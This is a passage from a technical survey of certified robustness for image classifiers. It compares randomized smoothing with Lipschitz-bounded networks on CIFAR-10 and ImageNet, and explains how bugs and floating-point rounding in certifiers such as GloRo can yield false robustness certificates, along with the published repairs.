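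The theorem assumes weights of moderate size, and Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate its bound. For two-layer ReLU networks, Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that the bound holds whatever the size of the weights, up to one logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) weakens the isoperimetry assumption but adds a condition on the model's capacity. While the original theorem concerns squared error, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, in which a model with too few parameters must have either a large Lipschitz constant or low confidence in its answers.

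Isoperimetry matters more than these extensions might suggest. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, found that on general distributions a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough to fit n training examples robustly. For such data, *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound hardly constrains the network. The number of parameters needed for robustness on real photographs therefore depends on how closely their distribution resembles the ones in the theorem, which nobody has established. A model can also avoid the theorem's bound by not fitting the noise, for instance if its developer stops training early.

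### Where the lost accuracy comes from

Every classifier must lose some accuracy where inputs with different correct labels lie less than 2r apart, because the balls of radius r around them overlap. This loss seems to be close to zero on the standard image sets at the usual l-infinity radii. Besides their own measurements, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues cite separate estimates of the minimum error under attack, which were also zero. The loss grows with the radius and may be large in tasks without clear boundaries between classes.

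The certification method causes a further loss of accuracy. In the earlier one-dimensional example, smoothing removed class B altogether, so if the base classifier was always correct, the smoothed classifier gets every input of that class wrong. On photographs, noise can likewise erase the small details that distinguish similar classes, and a larger σ erases more of them. For Lipschitz-bounded networks, the further loss comes from layers whose slope is smaller than the bound allows and from loss functions that increase the margin but reduce accuracy. Both methods also fail to certify some inputs at which the classifier is robust.

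Limited data and model size account for a further share of the lost accuracy, which looks like the largest share for adversarial training. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. Under a standard attack with a radius of 0.031, it classified about 93% of the training images correctly but only 43.5% of the test images. The network could evidently fit the training images robustly, but that robustness did not generalise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit memorisation, helped a little. When added to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and cut the gap between training and test images from 43 to 26 percentage points. These figures measure empirical robustness, so the shares might differ for a certified method.

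More data would presumably narrow the gap, but it may not restore clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training examples, but with more examples, the ordinary network had higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one.

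## Benchmark measurements of certified accuracy on images

Theorems limit the size of a certified radius, but the number of images a trained network certifies has to be measured. On standard test sets, randomized smoothing certifies more photographs than Lipschitz-bounded networks do, and at larger radii. Lipschitz-bounded networks need thousands of times less computation to certify each image, and their results on small images are now nearly as good.

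### How the tests work

Most papers use CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, and ImageNet, which has 50,000 validation images. A Lipschitz-bounded network computes its prediction and certified radius in one pass, so certifying a whole test set is easy. Randomized smoothing takes far more computation because it classifies many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, with a failure probability of 0.1%, and certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only every hundredth ImageNet validation image, 500 in total. According to Hu and colleagues, most later tests of smoothing have used at most 1,000 images.

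A sample of 500 images has a margin of error of about four percentage points. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network with σ = 0.5 on 2,048 photographs and measured a clean accuracy of 60.0%. The original sample of 500 had given 57%. A gap of two or three points between smoothing methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the researchers tested both on the same images.

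Radii are comparable only if they use the same units. Many networks rescale each colour channel, for example by subtracting its mean and dividing by 0.225. If noise is added after rescaling, a radius of 0.5 in the rescaled units is only about 0.11 on the original brightness scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues added the noise before rescaling, so their main results are in the original units. For comparisons with other methods, they used the other papers' rescaling, and they warn that those radii don't match the ones elsewhere in their paper.

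Papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks usually report l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Papers on smoothing usually report radii from 0.5 upwards. On an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 36 brightness levels, or 1,296 values by one level each, which is less than 1% of the values in the image. Even a radius of 3.0, the largest in the smoothing papers' ImageNet results, allows a change of only about two levels per value if the attacker spreads it evenly over the whole photograph.

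### Smoothing on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy in percent for several smoothed classifiers. The first three rows come from Cohen and colleagues, and the rest from Sun and colleagues, who used 10,000 noisy copies per image. Clean accuracy here is the share of images that the method classifies correctly without abstaining.

| Base classifier | σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
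|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (2019) | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same design | 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| Same design | 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT (2022) | 0.50 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Same networks | 1.00 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale smoothing (2024) | 0.50 or 1.00 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
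| Dual smoothing (2025) | 0.50 or 1.00 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

In the 2019 results, raising σ allows certification at larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. Certifying any images at radius 2.0 requires enough noise to reduce clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. With that much noise, the classifier still certifies 12% of images at radius 3.0. The summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper understates the loss of clean accuracy at radius 2.0, because it lists 19% certified accuracy there with σ = 0.50 and a clean accuracy of 57%. This must be an error, since even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius above about 1.9 at that noise level. Their appendix gives the correct values, 0% for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00.

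The diffusion denoiser, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, improved these results. In Sun and colleagues' version, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier, BEiT, has 305 million. With σ = 0.50, this version raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 52.4%. The gain at radius 1.5 was smaller, partly because of the number of copies sampled. With σ = 0.50 and 10,000 copies, an image can be certified at that radius only if no more than three copies disagree. Sun and colleagues didn't test σ = 0.25 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, that setting certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 49.5% for σ = 0.50, so the 64.4% certified on ImageNet at radius 0.5 may understate what the denoiser can do.

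Without noise, BEiT classifies 88.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Smoothing lowers this by about 14 points at σ = 0.50 and about 33 points at σ = 1.00. Denoising each noisy copy in several steps instead of one doesn't obviously help. According to the same paper, the extra steps add randomness and systematically lower clean accuracy. Taking a vote across several denoised versions of each copy increased certified accuracy but reduced clean accuracy further.

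The last two rows of the table compare dual smoothing with Jeong and Shin's multiscale smoothing, which also chooses the noise for each image, selecting the largest noise level at which it can certify the image. Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% for dual smoothing over multiscale smoothing at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These equal 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points.

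Neither multiscale smoothing nor dual smoothing beats the best fixed noise level by a meaningful amount at any radius in the table. The fixed σ of 0.50 is ahead up to radius 1.5, and at 2.0 the fixed σ of 1.00 matches multiscale smoothing and beats dual smoothing. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing also trails the best fixed level at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, and moves ahead only at about 1.75, where few images remain certified. Choosing the noise for each image is useful mainly when one classifier must certify images at both small and large radii. A developer who knows which radius matters can get higher certified accuracy from a fixed σ.

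Papers also report different results for nominally identical systems. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the same combination of diffusion denoiser and BEiT with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies. They measured 59.4% clean accuracy and 51.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, which is 15 and 13 points below Sun and colleagues' figures. Sampling error can't explain gaps that large, so some implementation detail must have a large effect.

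### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The next table gives accuracies, in percent, for Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 from 2021 to 2026. Hu and colleagues compiled the figures. The networks in the last three rows were also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform (2021) | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
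| Skew exponential (2021) | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| Block reflector (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Block reflector, synthetic data | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
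| LipNeXt, synthetic data | 256 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, synthetic data | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Progress has been steady at the smallest radius but less regular at the largest. AOL, from 2022, still has the best result at 108/255 among networks trained without synthetic data. Its training loss encourages wide margins, which lowers its clean accuracy to more than 13 points below that of the larger LipNeXt. Comparing two networks at a single radius can therefore be misleading, because their designers chose different balances between accuracy and robustness.

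Clean and certified accuracy are both lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the largest LipNeXt, trained with synthetic data, reaches 63.6% clean accuracy and certifies 28.3% of images at a radius of 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters certifies 18.0% at the same radius.

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for radii 36/255 and 1.0, each with a target radius in training of up to 1.5 times its test radius. The first, with two billion parameters, has 57.0% clean accuracy and certifies 41.2% of images at 36/255. The second has 41.0% clean accuracy and certifies 22.4% at 1.0. The earlier LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, certified 35.0% and 14.2% at the same radii. Because the two LipNeXt results come from different networks, they do not show that one system can have both 57.0% clean accuracy and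 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

Image transformers lag far behind these designs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified through its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. CertViT, an attempt at such a transformer, certified at most 21.7% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 36/255, according to results quoted by Zargarbashi and colleagues. Smoothing does not have this difficulty with transformers such as BEiT.

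### Returns on size and data

Hu and colleagues measured how network size affects certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes. They kept the depth at 32 layers and widened the network four times, doubling the parameter count each time, from about 64 million to one billion. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%. It therefore grew roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, by about 1.8 points per doubling. Clean accuracy rose faster, from 40.5% to 51.7%.

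Adding layers worked less well. With the width fixed, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 64 layers reached only 26.9% and 128 layers did no better. Among networks with one billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did better than both shallower and deeper ones.

Because of these diminishing returns, enlarging the network is an inefficient way to raise certified accuracy at larger radii. On the full set of 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.1% to 22.4%. If every further doubling also added 1.3 points, matching the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019 would take about 11 more doublings, which would make the network about 2,000 times as large. This extrapolation rests on a single doubling, so it is only a rough indication of the gap.

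Enlarging a network can lower its certified accuracy when the data set is small. Without synthetic images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images stops carrying over to new ones.

Synthetic data largely fixes this and helps most at the largest radius. For the block reflector network with 68 million parameters, adding it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.6 points and certified accuracy at the three radii by 7.7, 10.2 and 12.0 points. On ImageNet, it raised the certified accuracy of a block reflector network with 86 million parameters at radius 36/255 by 3.1 points, to 40.7%. That is half a point below LipNeXt, which has 23 times as many parameters but trained without synthetic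 images. Hu and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of their design on ImageNet, and LipNeXt might improve with the same data.

The mathematical construction of the layers, a focus of much of the research, now seems to matter less than data, network size and training. Lai and colleagues trained seven kinds of Lipschitz-bounded network with synthetic data, each with 59 to 83 million parameters. Their certified accuracies at 108/255 ranged from 52.2% to 54.5%. The network using the Cayley transform reached 54.3%, compared with 32.1% for the original 2021 version. The method for making the weights orthogonal stayed the same, so the improvement came from more data, a larger network and better training.

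### Comparing the two families

On ImageNet, randomized smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz-bounded networks at equal radii. At radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.1% for the smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 with σ = 0.5, while the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz-bounded network LipNeXt reaches 41.2%. At radius 1.0, smoothing reached 37% in 2019 and 52.4% with a diffusion denoiser, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt.

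The gap between randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks nearly closes on CIFAR-10. Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser and σ = 0.25 certifies 57.0% of images at radius 0.5, so it must certify at least that many at the smaller radius of 108/255, where LipNeXt with synthetic data certifies 55.8%. LipNeXt has the higher clean accuracy, at 92.7% against 86.6%. A developer who cares mostly about unaltered images and very small changes might reasonably prefer it.

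Smoothing leads partly because it can use any network, including very large pre-trained ones, but network size doesn't explain the whole lead. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a certified training method by Wong and colleagues, using the same small network design for both, and smoothing did better at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues note that the other method restricted the network so heavily during training that many of its weights became zero, whereas a base classifier for smoothing can use its full capacity.

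Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, a smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being false. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it requires many more noisy copies. The second claim is weak, because the same number of copies can give a much lower failure probability with a slightly smaller radius. In the earlier example with 99,000 matching votes out of 100,000, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the certified radius only from about 1.14 to 1.13. The largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify falls a little more, from about 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet depended very little on the failure probability.

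Computing time is the stronger objection. In 2019, certifying one image on a single consumer graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that speed, the sample of 500 ImageNet photographs takes about 15 hours, and the full validation set would take 64 days. Newer hardware hasn't solved the problem, because researchers have used it to run larger networks. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ordinary denoised smoothing and 23 seconds for dual smoothing, even with a much faster card and a tenth as many noisy copies as in 2019.

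Classifying an image without computing a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each photograph, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph and reached 65% accuracy. With 10,000 copies it took 15 seconds and reached 69%. It would have misclassified most of the images on which it abstained with 100 copies. A system could therefore use the smoothed classifier for every image and compute a certified radius only where somebody needs one.

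Lipschitz-bounded networks need their extra computation during training, and LipNeXt has reduced it considerably. On eight H100 processors, LipNeXt with two billion parameters took 17.8 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, while the block reflector network with 86 million took 10.5 minutes. Much of the saving comes from LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic.

### Proxy certificates

Several groups have tried to reduce the computation that smoothing needs by weakening the guarantee. Lin and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi, but the radius they compute is only an estimate. Zargarbashi and colleagues keep a precise guarantee, but it covers an average over many inputs. Their proxy certificate keeps the average rate of false approvals below a chosen limit, such as 5%. A false approval is an input that the proxy accepts although an attack has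 changed the prediction.

The proxy is a simple test. It adds noise once to the incoming image, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the network's score for it exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, the developer collects between 200 and 500 unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. Only images that the full certificate rejects can count as false approvals. With n calibration images, let k(λ) be the number that the full certificate rejects but the proxy approves. The developer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

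$$\frac{1 + k(\lambda)}{n + 1} \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where τ is the permitted error rate and r the radius. The right-hand side is the smoothing bound from Cohen and colleagues' proof, applied this time to the proxy's own decisions. Because the proxy adds noise to its input, an attacker who moves the image by r can raise the false-approval rate only by a limited amount. Calibrating on clean images to a stricter target leaves room for that increase.

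On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 and τ = 5%, the target is 2.7% at radius 0.14. The proxy approved 56.1% of the photographs, and 48.5% were approved and correctly classified, compared with 56.1% for the full certificate. The measured false-approval rate was 2.3%. The certification step took one pass of the network instead of 1,950. Including the 50 passes for the majority-vote prediction, the total fell from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39.

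The saving comes with lower certified accuracy, and the loss is steep at larger radii. The proxy reached 41.7% at radius 0.25, against 53.6% for the full certificate, and 28.0% against 47.6% at 0.5. At 0.75 the proxy certified nothing, because the left-hand side of the formula had to meet a target of about 0.08%. With 500 calibration images, the left-hand side can't fall below 1/501, or 0.2%, even if the proxy makes no false approvals. Meeting the target would take at least 1,200 images. A variant that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image avoids this limit. With the diffusion denoiser and BEiT, it approved 38.9% of photographs at radius 0.75, while the full certificate approved 59.8%.

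A developer can also use the proxy as a first filter and run the full certificate only on the images the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this approved 72.4% of photographs, slightly more than the full certificate alone, because the total includes the proxy's false approvals. The reduction in computation fell to a factor of 2.4, since the rejected images still need the full certificate.

The average guarantee limits false approvals to 5% of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects, so the share of approvals that are false can be higher. It could reach 9% if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, and 17% if it approves only 29%, as at radius 0.5. The errors may also cluster in particular classes. Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that the original images follow the same distribution as the calibration set, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit could favor those on which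 the proxy fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy for tasks such as auditing large data sets, where an occasional false approval does little harm.

At a radius of zero, the false-approval rate with BEiT was 5.8%, above the limit. The theorem allows this because it bounds the average rate over all possible calibration sets, so any particular set can give a higher rate. Under an attack designed for smoothed classifiers, the measured rate stayed below 5%.

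### The gap between certified and empirical robustness

The largest LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 55.8% at a distance of 108/255. The remaining 37% are classified correctly, but their robustness at that distance is unknown. An attack might show that some of them are not robust, but Hu and colleagues report no attacks. Doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but certified accuracy by only 0.9, which widened the gap between them. The larger network may well be more robust than its certificates show, but the published results don't establish this.

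These results are hard to compare with empirical defences because researchers usually test the two in different norms. The best adversarially trained network from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues kept 52.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change every value by about 8 brightness levels. LipNeXt certifies a similar share of images within an l2 radius of 108/255, but if the attacker spreads the change evenly, that radius covers about 2 levels per value, or about a quarter as much. The comparison is rough because the l2 certificate also covers larger changes concentrated in a few values, and a better attack could lower the 52.3%.

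Cohen and colleagues tested how close their certified radii were to the true safe distances by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each photograph that the classifier labeled correctly and certified at some radius R, they searched for an adversarial example at distances moderately larger than R. The attack took 20 steps, and at each step it averaged the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies to find the direction that most increased the classifier's expected loss. It succeeded on some photographs. For those, the true safe distance can't be much larger than R, so a sharper proof could increase the certified radius only slightly.

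The attack's failures are harder to interpret, because the image could be safe well beyond R or the attack could simply have been too weak. A smoothed classifier's answer changes only when another class overtakes the winner in the vote. The attack instead maximised the average loss, which does not always produce that change. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch and left the design of stronger attacks to others.

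## Certificates voided by errors in software and arithmetic

Programs computed every certified accuracy in the previous section. The theorems assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a program keeps a fixed number of digits (about seven in single precision, a common format for neural networks) and rounds the result of nearly every operation. The program may also contain bugs. Either kind of error can make the computed radius larger than the theorem allows, and an adversarial example may then lie inside the certified ball.

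### Flaws in the GloRo code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three ways to make the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo issue false certificates. GloRo is a training method that adds a "not certified" class to the network.

The most damaging flaw is in the calculation of the Lipschitz constant. The code repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's weights and rescales the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary length, but if the weights are so small that the length falls below 10⁻⁹, the rescaled vector is far too short and the estimated constant is far too small.

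To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST without robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network's scores and true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the code's estimate of the constant fell sharply. The code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Anyone could post such a model online, and users who checked it with the GloRo code would get the same false result.

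The second flaw is in how the code handles ties. To find the highest score among the other classes, it should remove only the winning class's score, but it removes every score equal to the winner's. If all the scores are equal, none remain and the input passes at any radius, even though it lies exactly on the decision boundary. A simple gradient search finds such inputs. The third flaw is due to rounding. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest size that single precision handles normally, the computed constant is zero and every radius passes.

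Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification, in this case the definition of a certificate. Once per network, the program computes a Lipschitz bound for the lead of each class over each other class. It multiplies bounds on the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. For each input, it then checks that the top class's lead over every other class exceeds the corresponding bound times the radius. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic can't cause a false certificate. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms.

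For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, the first stage took 17 minutes, and each input then took about 8 milliseconds. The program certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, against 95.76% for the GloRo code on the same network. On CIFAR-10, the first stage took 19 hours, and certified accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%, 0.22 points below the GloRo code's figure. The GloRo code is therefore nearly right on networks trained in good faith, but an attacker can prepare networks and inputs to exploit it.

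### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Even without the bug, the method in the GloRo code is unsafe for certification. The code uses power iteration, a standard way to estimate the spectral norm (largest singular value) of a matrix M. It starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and estimates the norm as ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. The norm is the maximum of this ratio over all nonzero vectors, so the estimate can be too small but never too large. An underestimate makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large.

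Take the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose norm is 2, and start power iteration from the vector (1, 3).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.140 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.709 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.974 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.998 | 2.000002 |

If the matrix is used as a two-class classifier with scores 2x₁ and x₂, an input with a margin of 0.60 lies 0.60/√5 = 0.268 from the decision boundary. The correct constant gives a certified radius of 0.212. The estimate of 1.140 gives 0.372, and a ball of that radius contains adversarial examples. After one step the radius is 0.248, which is safe only because the general formula is conservative for this classifier. If the starting vector is (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 after any number of steps, which gives a false radius of 0.424.

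The last column of the table shows an alternative from Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. Gram iteration replaces the whole matrix with MᵀM at each step, which squares every singular value. It then takes the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of the squared singular values, and undoes the squaring:

$$\|M\|_2 \le \|M_k\|_F^{1/2^k}, \qquad M_0 = M, \quad M_{k+1} = M_k^\top M_k.$$

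The sum includes the largest singular value, so the bound is never too small. Each squaring makes that value dominate the others, so the bound tightens very quickly. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller but still valid.

On 100 random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps, while power iteration typically needed more than 2,000. In a trained ResNet-18, an earlier method based on power iteration underestimated one layer's Lipschitz constant, giving 2.03 when the reference value was 2.05. If 20 layers each had this 1% error, the certified radius would be about 22% too large.

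Gram iteration's guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. The Dafny program shortens its fractions to 16 decimal places at each step and adds a bound on the resulting error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) runs the iteration in double precision, tracks the rounding error, and proves that the result is never too small. This is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions.

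### Rounding at the edge of the ball

For a two-class linear classifier with score wᵀx + b, the exact radius is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked programs that compute this formula. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring points by changing coordinates of the perturbation to adjacent floating-point numbers. Rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large about half the time, so the certified ball can contain a point with a different label.

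The attack's success rate depends on how the distance to that point is measured. In the weak threat model, the program computes the distance in ordinary arithmetic, so the result may be rounded down. The attack succeeded on about 50% of random linear classifiers in this model. In the strong threat model, which uses a guaranteed upper bound on the distance, the attack succeeded on about 5%. For linear classifiers trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% in the weak model and 0.16% in the strong model.

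*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that two neural network verifiers were unsound for similar reasons. Jin and colleagues found an adversarial example for each of 9,671 MNIST images on a small ordinary network, then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust up to that example's distance from the image. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the images (15.8%) in the weak threat model.

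These cases contradict the theorems but make little difference to security. In one, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and the attack succeeded at a distance smaller by one unit in the last digit. An attacker allowed a very slightly larger change would succeed even without rounding error. Jin and colleagues warn that subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius won't work in every case, since they constructed one with an error of about 1,000. But that case has inputs in the billions and a radius above 10¹⁶, so the relative error is still tiny.

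The proposed fix is interval arithmetic. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up at each operation, and reports the lower bound on the radius. This reduced the success rate of the attack on random linear classifiers to zero in both threat models.

### Rounding inside the network

Even an error-free certifier can be wrong about the network that runs, because rounding makes that network's output move in small jumps. The running network therefore has no Lipschitz constant, no matter how smooth the function it approximates is. Murray found that the verified Dafny program issued false certificates for this reason. For ordinarily trained networks in single precision, they occurred only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual radii.

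An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit of an MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel almost exactly, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant. But single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding one million to a small number and subtracting it again rounds the number to a multiple of 0.0625. For example, 0.02 becomes 0 and 0.04 becomes 0.0625.

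Altering the network lowered its accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, and 9,549 of the 10,000 test images still had certificates at radius 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found another 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same method voided at least 370 (7.9%) of the certificates on CIFAR-10.

Murray's repair bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere in the ball, and requires the margin to cover this movement as well as the usual Lipschitz term. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the attacks had shown to be false. Certified accuracy drops only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in double precision before deployment recovers most of the loss. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program, so it could still have bugs like those in the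 GloRo code.

The order of operations also affects rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision with downward rounding, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. Szász et al. built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular order or precision, and every verifier they tested missed it. A certificate that accounts for rounding is therefore valid only for the kinds of arithmetic its proof covers.

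### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Rounding can invalidate the central step of the proof behind randomized smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, noticed that a noisy pixel retains information about its original value, because rounding makes some sums unreachable from some starting values. Their simplest base classifier subtracts a fixed number a from the noisy pixel and adds it back. It returns 1 if the result exactly equals the noisy pixel, as it always would in real arithmetic, and 0 otherwise.

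With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, the classifier returned 1 for nearly all of 100,000 noisy copies of a pixel with value 210/255, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of a black pixel. The standard calculation certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the smoothed classifier gives a different answer for black, which is only 0.82 away.

The proof relies on overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images. In floating-point arithmetic, for most pixel values, changing the value by two brightness levels or less is enough to make at least 1% of its noisy values unreachable from the new value. If this holds for half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million, so the two distributions can have almost no overlap.

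Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that smoothing certified as correct at radius 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The construction requires knowing the test images in advance, so someone could use it to fake a benchmark result or a regulator's test, but training is unlikely to produce such a classifier by accident.

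Their repair relies on image files storing brightness in whole levels. The program draws each noisy value already rounded to a whole level, using random integers and precisely calculated probabilities, so no trace of the original value remains. For a trained ResNet-110 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with this method and 60.2% with the standard one. Certification took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the standard method, if the program reused one set of noise samples for all images. With fresh noise for each image, it took 31.7 seconds.

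Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on smoothed classifiers, with success rates of up to 21.11%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them, and object that the attack tries many candidates and counts a bare majority of sampled votes as a change of answer, so some successes may be due to chance in the sampling. Jin and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, since the success rate fell from 21.11% with votes from 100 noisy copies to 4.79% with 10,000.

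### Low-precision training

LipNeXt's certificates rely on every layer being 1-Lipschitz, which for its weight matrices means exact orthogonality. Hu and colleagues train it in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. The optimiser regularly restores orthogonality, but storing the result in bfloat16 would introduce a new error. Each of LipNeXt's 32 blocks multiplies by three such matrices. If rounding let each matrix stretch some vector by 0.1%, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would be 1.001⁹⁶, or about 1.10, and radii computed with a constant of 1 could be 10% too large.

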